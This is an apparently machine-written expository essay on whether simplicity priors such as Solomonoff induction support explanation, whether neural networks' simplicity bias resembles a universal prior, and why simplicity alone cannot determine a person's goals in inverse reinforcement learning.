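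A defender can reply that short programs tend to contain a model of whatever produced the data. Suppose you take 1,000 photographs while walking around a room. Storing them separately, at a million bits each, takes a billion bits. A program could instead store the layout of the room once, in 50 million bits, and calculate each photograph from the position of the camera, at 100 bits per position, for a total of about 50.1 million bits. The shortest way to encode the photographs is therefore to represent the room, even though the data consist only of photographs.

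This reply handles the old philosophical worry about whether objects exist unobserved better than one might expect. Consider a program that deletes the furniture whenever it is out of view and restores it when the camera turns back. It outputs the same photographs as a program that leaves the furniture alone, but on any ordinary machine it is longer because it needs extra instructions for deleting and restoring. Universal induction therefore gives more weight to the program in which the furniture continues to exist.

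The reply fails when the same program can simulate two different theories. To simulate moving clocks and measuring rods under special relativity, a programmer can pick a frame of reference (a standard of what counts as being at rest) and do all the calculations in it. In Lorentz's theory, one frame is special because the ether is at rest in it. A programmer who simulates Lorentz's theory in that frame can write the same code. The theories differ over whether the chosen frame is a real feature of the world or just a convenient choice for the calculations. Program length gives no reason to prefer either theory, because the same program works for both.

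It is less clear whether this matters for explanation. On Woodward's account, Newton's theory of gravity explains the motions of the planets, even though general relativity has no gravitational force, because Newton described to a very good approximation how those motions depend on masses and distances. Such an explanation may have to mention things nobody can observe, if the facts depend on them, but it doesn't have to be right about everything that exists. Someone who accepts this account can agree that programs leave questions about existence open and still deny that this makes them worse explanations.

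### Likely and lovely explanations

Universal induction averages over hypotheses and never accepts one. According to Cabrera, philosophers typically see inference to the best explanation as a rule for accepting hypotheses, though much recent work treats it more modestly, as a rule for judging how far the evidence supports them. Only the more modest rule is easy to reconcile with averaging.

For prediction, averaging the forecasts of rival theories, weighted by their probabilities, is better than accepting the most probable theory. Suppose that one theory has a probability of 60 per cent and gives rain tomorrow a 90 per cent chance, while its only rival gives rain a 10 per cent chance. The average forecast is 58 per cent, but someone who accepts the more probable theory will forecast 90 per cent. If we use the average as the probability of rain, the expected log loss is 0.98 bits for the 58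 per cent forecast and 1.48 bits for the 90 per cent forecast.

But a weighted average of several hypotheses' predictions doesn't explain what happened. If a rash has a 60 per cent chance of being caused by an infection and a 40 per cent chance of being caused by an allergy, the average may give the best forecast of how the rash will develop, but the actual cause is one or the other. Defenders of universal induction can reply that when you need a single hypothesis, you can take the one with the most weight, which is roughly what a two-part code does.

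That reply assumes that the most probable explanation is the one people want. Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. *Inference to the Best Explanation: The General Account* (Norton 2018) explains that Lipton needed this distinction because, if "best" just means "likeliest", inference to the best explanation is the empty advice to think that the most probable hypothesis is the most probable. Lipton proposed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

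A likely explanation isn't always a lovely one. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so" is almost certainly true but gives almost no understanding. An account of how the drug acts on receptors in the brain is much lovelier but takes more bits to state. If the data cover only opium and sleep, this account doesn't shorten the description of the data enough to offset those extra bits. It does if the data also include related drugs with similar effects, and other drugs that reverse those effects by blocking the same receptors. So universal induction favours the lovelier explanation when it also predicts a wider range of facts, and otherwise favours the barer one.

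This seems right as an account of what to believe. For a long time, doctors had strong evidence that aspirin relieves pain but none about how. Woodward points out that it would have been strange to infer a particular mechanism from that evidence merely because knowing the mechanism would be illuminating. The claim that aspirin relieves pain by that mechanism entails that aspirin relieves pain, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second.

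As Cabrera describes Lipton's account, people first use background knowledge to filter out implausible candidates, then choose among the few that remain by their loveliness, or explanatory quality. A defender of universal induction could accept something similar, in which people use the weights to identify the serious hypotheses and then choose among those for the sake of understanding. The theory of program length would then give no guidance at the second stage.

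### Explanation as a goal of its own

Many true, well-supported claims are not worth having. Woodward's example is an exact description of where every fallen leaf lay in a Pittsburgh neighbourhood at 3 p.m. on 7 November 2023. Scientists look for particular kinds of truths, and Woodward argues that explanatory truths are one such kind. On his account, you explain something by showing how it would have been different if other things had been different.

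Universal induction doesn't make this distinction. Log loss counts every bit equally, so a predictor gains as much from a bit about the leaves as from a bit about the orbit of Mars. A defender might answer that the leaves lie in no particular pattern, so a search for truths that compress a lot of data would lead to physics rather than maps of leaves. That answers the leaf example well, but some patterns compress data without explaining them. Barometer readings help compress weather records because storms tend to follow when the needle falls, but they don't explain the storms, since pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

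Woodward also doubts that simplicity could be a goal in itself. People who say why they want simple theories usually mention something else, such as ease of calculation, whereas someone who wants to know why the dinosaurs died out doesn't seem to need a further reason. He also doubts that unification is a goal in itself. A successful unified theory, such as Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, answers questions that earlier theories could not, and Woodward thinks this accounts for its appeal without counting unification as a separate merit.

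A separate part of his argument is about evidence. A concrete version of his main example might be a survey which finds that people who take a certain vitamin catch fewer colds. The vitamin may prevent colds, or health-conscious people may both take vitamins and avoid infection. The vitamin hypothesis is simpler, with one causal arrow instead of two and no third factor, but researchers do not regard it as better supported for that reason. They run a randomised trial. If health-consciousness turns out to be responsible, nobody will say that it explains the survey less well than the vitamin would have.

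This is a real problem for a simplicity prior. If the third factor adds 5 bits, the prior favours the vitamin explanation by 32 to 1, and a researcher who believed those odds might not bother with the trial. Defenders can best answer by counting what researchers already know as part of the input. Researchers have seen many correlations that turned out to have a hidden common cause, so a third factor may add few extra bits or none. But then the odds depend almost entirely on the researchers' experience rather than on the number of arrows.

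Woodward recommends replacing inference to the best explanation with what he calls inference to the only explanation. Scientists list the possible explanations and look for evidence that rules out all but one. Explanatory thinking helps them decide what to look for. If smoking causes lung cancer, it probably does so because smoke carries something harmful into the lungs, so one would expect heavier smokers to have more cancer and filters to reduce the risk. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer, but that gives no reason to expect either result. To fit them, one would have to add variants of the gene that make people smoke more and also give them more cancer, and others that make people prefer filters and also protect them. Woodward says that the extra evidence decides the case, not the quality of the explanation. A Bayesian would hardly disagree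 in this case, and would say that the smoking hypothesis has a higher likelihood than the original gene hypothesis and a higher prior than the version with the added variants.

They come closest in cases of fine-tuning, which Woodward allows as the one exception to his view. A theory is finely tuned if it fits the data only when its adjustable numbers or starting conditions take very specific values that nothing else supports. For example, early models of the big bang needed very special starting conditions to produce the universe we see. Later models, in which the universe briefly expanded extremely fast, produce some of the same features from a wide range of starting conditions. Woodward thinks that finely tuned theories explain less well and are sometimes also less well supported.

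Program length measures this kind of tuning. If one setting in 2⁵⁰ produces the observed universe, it takes about 50 bits to specify, whereas if half of all settings do, one bit is enough. Woodward leaves open why nobody complains that an explanation of the tides is tuned, even though it requires particular values for the moon's mass and distance. Counting bits suggests an answer. Perhaps nobody complains because those values also help to predict many other things, such as the paths of spacecraft, so a description of all the data states them once and uses them repeatedly. A number that accounts for only one fact may take as many bits to state as it saves.

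Woodward hesitates to turn tuning into probabilities, especially for the initial conditions of the universe, where it is unclear what would make one setting more probable than another. The choice of machine raises the same difficulty. Still, the reply captures much of the appeal of the one explanatory virtue he accepts as evidence, but it does not affect his claim that people want explanations for their own sake.

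### Norton's challenge to both sides

John Norton doubts that there is any general rule for the two sides to argue over. Philosophers have taken explaining to mean deducing from a law, raising a probability, citing a cause or unifying different facts. Norton sees nothing common to these accounts that could make explanatory power count as evidence everywhere. Attempts to be more precise only add more terms that need defining. In the 1970s, Paul Thagard proposed judging explanations by how many kinds of fact they cover, how simple they are and whether they resemble explanations already known to work. He could not exactly define variety of facts or simplicity, and conceded that the three standards can conflict.

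Norton then examines Lipton's main example, the work of Ignaz Semmelweis at a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Many more women died of childbed fever in one of the hospital's two divisions than in the other. After trying other differences without success, Semmelweis guessed that doctors and students were carrying material from autopsies on their hands. He had them wash in a chlorine solution, and deaths in the worse division fell below those in the other. Norton argues that Semmelweis settled the question by changing one thing and seeing the difference it made, as John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes recommend, and that the idea of a lovely explanation adds nothing to this account.

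In Norton's other cases, scientists first show that a hypothesis does better than its rivals, either because the evidence contradicts the rivals or because the rivals carry an "evidential debt", meaning they need assumptions for which there is no evidence. They then conclude that no other hypothesis would do better.

When an explanation posits an unseen object, later observation may or may not confirm that the object exists. Astronomers explained the odd orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, and then they found Neptune. They explained a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found a planet near the sun that would account for it. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 with no extra assumption. The two inferences to an unseen planet had the same form and appealed to the same virtues, but observation confirmed only the first.

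Norton calls the second step fragile because the true hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. Special knowledge of the field can sometimes make it safer. Woodward gives the example of physicists who used what they knew about gravity to describe a broad class of rivals to general relativity with a small set of measurable numbers and principles. A single test could then rule out many theories at once, including ones that nobody had worked out in detail. A randomised trial similarly guards against hidden common causes, because the experimenters know how they assigned the treatments.

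The challenge applies to simplicity as much as to explanation, since Norton treats appeals to both as standing in for facts about the subject at hand. Universal induction requires someone to choose a machine, and a sensible choice draws on such facts, even though the method looks like a general rule. A defender can answer that "evidential debt" is itself a general idea, since each unsupported assumption lowers a hypothesis's prior by an amount we can express in bits. That is a fair answer, and it gives Norton's cases a common form, but how many bits of debt an unseen planet should add still depends on what astronomers know about planets.

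### What a perfect predictor would lack

A reasoner who predicted everything as well as possible, including the effects of actions, would know that sawing the pole will shorten the shadow and that a screen will not shorten the pole. The flagpole argument is therefore about prediction, apart from Elliott and Lange's question of what causal direction consists in. Woodward's claim that simplicity is not evidence and Norton's claim that no general rule sets the odds are also about prediction, because both affect which forecasts to trust before all the evidence is in.

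The reasoner still could not say whether there is an ether if every experiment would come out the same either way. Good forecasts alone also would not tell it which theory to accept when several share the weight, or which questions are worth answering. The arguments from realism and acceptance, and Woodward's claim that explanation is a goal in its own right, are only about understanding, so better predictions would not answer them.

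## How far the simplicity bias of neural networks resembles a universal prior

Neural networks, like universal induction, tend to settle on simple solutions when many fit the data, but unlike universal induction, they can be run on a computer. If they favour the same kind of simplicity as Solomonoff's prior, then the guarantees and objections that apply to that prior also apply to them.

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine what it computes. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing all the parameters slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so a vast number of parameter settings fit those examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Most of these settings would be useless on new examples,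 but training usually finds one that does well.

### Networks with random parameters

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied which functions a network computes before any training. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function f is the network's prior probability for f. The procedure resembles feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and recording what it prints.

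To estimate a function's complexity, they applied a Lempel-Ziv algorithm to its 128 bits. Such algorithms shorten a string by referring back to phrases that have already occurred, as many file compressors do. With K(f) standing for this estimate and a and b for constants, the prior obeyed a limit that falls exponentially:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The rate of decline matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the prior of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about as likely to have a complexity K of 20 bits as of 120. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with 120 bits are together about a million times as probable as those with 20, so nearly every random draw is complex.

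Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in networks whose units apply the tanh function by drawing the parameters from a wider bell curve. This moves the network from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the most chaotic network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. In the ordered network, the bias towards simple functions and the larger number of complex ones nearly cancelled out.

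They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. The ordered network made clearly fewer errors than the chaotic one when the target function was simple. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

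Earlier studies had found that networks favour simple functions and generalise well, but could hardly vary the bias to test its effect. Widening the bell curve might change things other than the prior, such as how training proceeds, so the researchers also tried to predict the results from the prior. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 1 in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. The researchers multiplied likelihoods like this by the prior for each level of complexity to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found from 1,000 random starting points.

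Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs behaved similarly, doing worse on new images the further they were into the chaotic regime. These systems are too large for the same calculation, so the argument here relies on their similarity to the small case.

### What a file compressor misses

The experiments show a bias toward functions that Lempel-Ziv can compress, which need not be the functions with short programs. A universal prior favours the binary digits of pi because a short program prints them, but Lempel-Ziv can hardly compress them because they look random. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any good predictor has to exploit visible regularities. A preference for such regularities is therefore not enough to show that a network performs Solomonoff induction.

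The strings are also only 128 bits long. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's priors can have any distribution over strings of one fixed length, depending on the universal machine. A match on such short strings therefore cannot single out a universal prior. Sterkenburg finds it hardly meaningful to call the networks' prior a proxy for "the" universal prior, since there is more than one.

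*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) gives the comparison some support. It proves that adding layers to one kind of layered machine moves the probabilities of its outputs toward algorithmic probability, the probability that a random program would produce them. With still more layers, the outputs become always true or always false.

For larger networks, researchers use other measures of simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP models, which match images with descriptions, and counted a model as simpler if it responded more to gradual changes across an image and less to fine detail. Simpler models tended to do better on images unlike those they had trained on, while more complex models were more robust to images altered to fool them. Even under a single measure, then, how much simplicity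 bias is useful depends on the task.

A network can also learn to imitate universal induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine, with caps on their length and running time, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. Larger networks did better, and large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks. But the preference for short programs came from the training data, and the researchers did not try to explain what preferences networks bring to other kinds of data.

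### The share of parameter space

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a bound on the total log loss of neural networks that closely resembles the one for universal induction. In the network bound, parameter settings replace programs, and a function's weight is the share of all settings that compute it.

Suppose a learner starts by treating every setting in some large box as equally probable. It predicts by averaging over all of them, and after each label it reweights them by Bayes' rule. Pick any setting w*. Let s be the share of the box whose settings give nearly the same predictions as w*, with log-probabilities that differ by at most ε bits on every possible input. The average over the whole box is at least as large as the contribution from that share, so for any N labels

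$$P_{\text{learner}}(\text{labels})\;\ge\; s\times 2^{-N\varepsilon}\times P_{w^*}(\text{labels})$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a limit on the learner's total loss:

$$L_{\text{learner}}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{s}+N\varepsilon+L_{w^*}$$

Here log₂(1/s) is the number of bits needed to locate the function in parameter space, and L with the subscript w* is the loss of w*. Nε is the extra loss from accepting approximate matches, which the proof allows because locating an exact match could take infinitely many bits. If s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, then over 10,000 predictions the learner's total loss is at most 110 bits more than that of w*. Bushnaq states the result for expected loss when a probabilistic program produces yes-or-no labels.

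The learner starts with no preference for simplicity, but simple functions tend to take up more of the parameter space. In a network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, a function that needs exact values for 50 parameters and works whatever the others are takes up 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the space. A function that needs exact values for all 1,000 takes up only 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. Short programs gain weight in a universal prior in the same way, because many different strings of unused bits can follow them.

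Singular learning theory, an older account of Bayesian learning on networks, assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Bushnaq's proof assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so it still holds out of distribution, for instance when a network that learned from outdoor photographs of animals starts to receive indoor ones. But settings must agree with w* on every input that might come up, not just on average, so fewer of them count toward the share.

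The bound still allows a large error in a new situation. Suppose a network learns to tell water birds from land birds using photographs in which every water bird is on water and every land bird is on land. A function that depends only on the background has a share of 2⁻²⁰, and one that depends on the bird has a share of 2⁻¹²⁰. Both fit every training label, so the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the background. When the learner first sees a duck on a lawn, it gives the right answer a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and loses 100 bits. The correct label then rules out the background function, and the total loss stays within the bound. But if the network's parameters are fixed once it is deployed, labels can't correct it. It can make the same mistake whenever it sees a duck on a lawn, and the bound does not apply.

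The proof also assumes exact Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings, whereas gradient descent ends at a single one. Gradient descent may also favour functions whose settings are easy to reach over functions that take up a large share of the settings. Mingard and colleagues report that, across many data sets and types of network, gradient descent finds each function about as often as Bayes' rule would predict. They also think that it adds biases of its own, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in large language models.

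A participant in the forum discussion *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* doubts that the analogy with random programs is enough reason to expect even exactly Bayesian networks to generalise well. Bushnaq's bound partly addresses this doubt by guaranteeing a low total loss whenever some function with a large share predicts well, but it does not show whether such a function exists for a given task.

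### Small weights and short programs

Even if a network were exactly Bayesian, its prior might be quite unlike Solomonoff's. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner that mixes programs does nearly as well as one that mixes parameter settings, given enough time and memory, because programs can simulate networks. The reverse is probably false in general, because the proof counts any family of functions with adjustable parameters as a network, even a family of polynomials. The reverse might still hold for networks that can themselves run programs, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps.

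Bushnaq tried to prove this for transformers and found it hard to keep unused parameters from interfering with the computation. The attempts kept producing a penalty that was a multiple of the program's length, whereas changing the universal machine adds only a constant. If the multiple were 2, a 1,000-bit program could take up 2,000 bits of parameter space, and a million-bit program could take up two million.

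Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects networks with program length in a different way. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero and so limits their norm, a measure of their total size. Musat considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store every parameter with the same limited precision. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, then for complex functions the smallest norm of any such network that computes the function approaches K/log₂K, in suitable units. The logarithm appears because most of the information in a nonzero parameter is in its position, and stating one position among a million takes about 20 bits.

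With suitable weight decay, the best network therefore gives nearly as short a two-part code as the best program, at least in the limit of very complex tasks. But training may not find that network, and the theorem concerns only the single best solution, whereas Solomonoff's prior covers all of them. Musat also found that when the parameters of ever larger networks are drawn independently at random, either almost no networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives for transformers would lead to optimal compression in the limit, up to a constant, but warns that they may be hard to optimise.

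### How many examples it takes to drop a shortcut

If trained networks behave like two-part codes, we should be able to predict when they will stop using a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the birds in the training photographs are in the wrong setting, like the duck on the lawn. The background shortcut takes 20 bits to state and errs 5 per cent of the time. The true rule takes 120 bits and never errs. Correcting a predictor that errs 5 per cent of the time costs 0.286 bits per label on average, so after N examples the total lengths in bits are

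$$\text{shortcut: } 20+0.286N\qquad\qquad \text{true rule: } 120$$

After 100 examples the shortcut is well ahead, at about 49 bits. The totals meet when N is 100/0.286, or about 350. After 1,000 examples the shortcut needs 306 bits and the true rule still needs 120. The crossover comes later if exceptions are rarer:

| Shortcut's error rate in training | Cost per label | Examples before the true rule is shorter |
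|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 bits | about 210 |
| 5% | 0.286 bits | about 350 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | about 1,240 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 8,770 |
| 0% | 0 bits | never |

If the shortcut never errs in training, its total stays at 20 bits, and more data of the same kind will never make the true rule preferable. A few dozen examples of ducks on lawns would do more to favor the true rule than a million examples of ducks on ponds.

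Marty and colleagues had a network judge whether handwritten digits in images were smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some deliberate noise. Its colour also correlated with the answer in much of the data and was easier to learn. Every image also had a pattern of pixels along one edge, which was hard to use as a clue because the network had to memorise many different patterns.

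The researchers measured a rule's length by scrambling every feature except the one the rule used, training a network on the result, and adding up the extra loss the network incurred before it had learned the rule. A rule thus counted as simple if a network could learn it from few examples. From these lengths they calculated how many examples a network should need before it switched from one feature to another. Then they trained fresh networks on data sets of many sizes and looked for the switch. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the calculated optimum jumps from one feature to the other.

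More data sometimes made the networks less robust. In the experiment, their reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then declined. To see how this could happen, suppose noise in the labels makes the true rule err 10 per cent of the time, while a rule that also uses memorised edge patterns errs only 5 per cent of the time but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The second rule saves 0.183 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description after about 5,500 examples, but it fails on new images with different edge patterns.

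The correlation is good evidence that these networks trade length against accuracy much as a two-part code does, but not that the relevant length is program length, because the researchers measured length by how quickly networks learn. A network with different prior training would give different lengths. If earlier training on other photographs shortened the description of the true rule about birds from 120 bits to 40, the crossover would come after 70 examples instead of 350. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps. They also note that their theory considers rules that use entirely separate features, while in real data many features are partly informative and interact.

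### Benign interpolation

Neural networks favour solutions that are simple by several measures, and they also tend to generalise well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that nobody has yet justified the claim that networks generalise well because their solutions are simple.

In benign interpolation, a network fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Statisticians traditionally took a perfect fit as a warning that a model had captured noise. This view draws on a theorem about model classes, where a class is the set of models a learner can choose from. A class is simple in the theorem's sense if it has little capacity to fit arbitrary labels. When a model from a simple class fits the training data well, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so the model will probably do about as well on new data from the same source.

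Networks do not meet the theorem's condition. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers assigned random labels to the images in a standard data set, and ordinary networks learned those labels almost perfectly. A class of models that can fit random labels is not simple, so many researchers have appealed instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, such as its small parameters, smoothness or short description.

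Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the theorem does not support this move. Its guarantee still holds for a simple class made up entirely of complicated models. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have a short formula with only one adjustable number, yet as a class they have unlimited capacity. They know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models to success on new data. Without one, calling the models simple makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of Ockham's razor.

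The experiments on Boolean functions fit this diagnosis, since the bias helped with simple targets but was of little use with complex ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend the assumption. One is that the world is simple, though this seems too strong as a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third is that the assumption holds only in particular domains, such as photographs, and needs a separate defence in each.

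One reply is that such theorems do exist. Suppose someone fixes a coding language before seeing any data, and a learner then finds a 120-bit rule that fits 1,000 random examples perfectly. A rule that errs at least 10 per cent of the time has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵², of fitting all 1,000. Fewer than 2¹²¹ rules are that short, so the probability that any of them with such a high error rate fits every example is below 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion. Musat uses a theorem of this kind to bound the error of any single network that fits its training data, in terms of the size of its parameters. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) proves that noise does some harm, but only a limited amount, to the accuracy of the shortest program that reproduces every label in a noisy training set, including the wrong ones.

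These theorems apply to individual models, but the proof works by counting short rules, and every language has equally few of them, even one that gives its short codes to absurd rules. The theorems would still hold in such a language, but hardly any short rule would fit real data. The count therefore doesn't explain why the models that networks favour fit real data so often, which is what Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know. They make a similar point about a related family of bounds, which are tight only if the models that fit the data compress well under a prior chosen in advance.

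### A defence from universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the classical theory has its own gap, because choosing a small class of functions guards against a lucky fit but does not show which small class contains a good function. Their example uses the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. A learner sees that a function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and has to guess its value at 0. The natural guess is the function x, which gives 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits and gives 9. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 361 members, and the second belongs to another class of the same size. Past experience cannot show which class to choose without a further assumption, because working out which classes succeed is another learning problem.

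Their solution is to favour predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them for someone who already has certain information, such as everything on the internet. Let q be that information, x the data and p the code of any rival predictor. Then universal induction with access to q satisfies

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\stackrel{+}{\le}\;\text{MI}^q(p:x)$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits that p would save someone who already has q and wants to describe x. As before, the plus sign means that the inequality holds up to a constant. A rival can therefore do much better than universal induction only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. For example, a program that contained next year's match results would predict them very well, but nobody can write that program now.

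This is probably the best available justification for preferring short programs, because it doesn't assume that the world is simple. It also makes the choice of universal machine less important, since anyone with a more suitable machine can include a description of it in q. But it justifies a predictor that nobody can run, and it limits the total loss of a learner who keeps receiving the right answers. It can explain the success of actual networks only if they approximate this predictor.

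Ebtekar and colleagues offer some evidence that neural networks favor short programs, as a universal prior does. For instance, they cite a proof that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of parameter space. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not equivalent to them. It is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it implies for gradient descent.

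### What would settle the matter

A proof that transformers do nearly as well as programs, with a penalty that does not grow with the program's length, would mean that a transformer's prior gives short programs at least as much weight as Solomonoff's does, up to a constant factor, as the prior of another universal machine would. A proof that the penalty must grow with the program's length would show that the resemblance is weaker.

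An experiment could test whether random networks favour functions with short programs or only those that file compressors can shrink. Some functions have tables of answers that Lempel-Ziv cannot compress but a short program can generate, as it can the digits of pi. If random networks compute these functions more often than others with the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, they favour short programs even when the compressor cannot detect them. Counting random draws would not work for tables of 128 bits, because functions with such high Lempel-Ziv complexity are far too rare to turn up even in 100 million draws. Researchers would need smaller tables or a better way to estimate how much of parameter space each function occupies.

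Estimating those shares would also help test whether the Bayesian account holds for networks trained by gradient descent. Bushnaq asks whether the shares could be estimated for real networks with a sampling method that adds noise to gradient descent, which is already used to estimate a similar quantity in singular learning theory. Researchers could then estimate the shares of a shortcut and a true rule that fit the same training data, predict which one a network will learn, and check the prediction on inputs where the two give different outputs. If gradient descent regularly led to the function with the smaller share, the Bayesian account would be wrong about trained networks, even if it was right about random ones.

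## Why data and simplicity together can leave a learned goal undetermined

A simplicity prior can distinguish between two goals that fit the same data only if one is clearly simpler, and it favors the right goal only if that goal is the simpler one. Both conditions can fail, and the problem is worst when an observer tries to infer people's goals from their behavior.

Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. The system watches someone act and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation based on how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify the reward and the system learns to act in ways that earn it. Most inverse methods assume that people do what is best according to their own values, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a general method has to infer how they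 reason as well as what they want.

### Three accounts of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R covers what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including every bias and blunder. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

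$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only π. Suppose Maya always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Here are three ways to divide her policy:

| Account | Her rewards | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for morning coffee and evening tea, 0 for the alternatives | takes the option with the highest reward |
| Contrary | −1 for morning coffee and evening tea, 0 for the alternatives | takes the option with the lowest reward |
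| Indifferent | 0 for everything | drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour on every day of Maya's life, so watching her for longer cannot distinguish them. But they differ on what a robot built to help her should do. In the morning, it should bring her coffee if the rational account is right and tea if the contrary account is right. If the indifferent account is right, it need not bring either.

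The rational account seems right for Maya only because her habit contains no mistakes. Suppose she also sets an alarm every night, sleeps through it and misses her train. A sensible observer would say that she wants to catch the train but is bad at getting up, whereas the rational account assigns a reward of 1 to missing the train.

### Nearly equal lengths

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior based on Kolmogorov complexity does not rule out the absurd accounts.

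Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that produce the policy become a program for it when we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no account can be shorter than 9,980 bits. We can build the indifferent account by taking the program for the policy and adding "do this whatever the rewards, and set all rewards to zero". If the addition takes 50 bits, the indifferent account is at most 10,050 bits long, so no other account can be more than 70 bits shorter. The same argument works for the rational and contrary accounts.

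A lead of 70 bits would still be decisive for anyone who took the prior literally, since it multiplies the odds by 2⁷⁰. The proof therefore allows a sensible account to win. But Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every account has a mirror image, which reverses both the rewards and the planner. The mirror image of "Maya wants to catch the train and is bad at getting up" is "Maya wants to miss the train and is bad at staying in bed". A programmer who stores the rewards with their signs reversed, and writes "take the lowest" instead of "take the highest", needs hardly any extra bits, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real wants from their exact opposite.

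They also conjecture that sensible accounts are much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to include a lot of detail about how far each choice reflects a bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, between and within cultures, so the policy alone may not contain the answer. If a sensible account needed 500 bits beyond the policy, it would be 450 bits longer than the indifferent account.

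This part of the argument is weaker because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may already contain something like goals and biases, just as the shortest program for a thousand photographs of a room contains the room's layout. A sensible account would then need few extra bits. But the indifferent account could use the same program and count all of it as part of the planner, so the two accounts would be about equally long.

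The result depends on the programming language, as any result about program length does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express steps like "reverse the rewards" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the indifferent account runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three accounts in the table, but it would admit others that divide the complexity just as arbitrarily.

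### Are the missing assumptions explanatory?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that a few of them might be enough to determine the rest from data.

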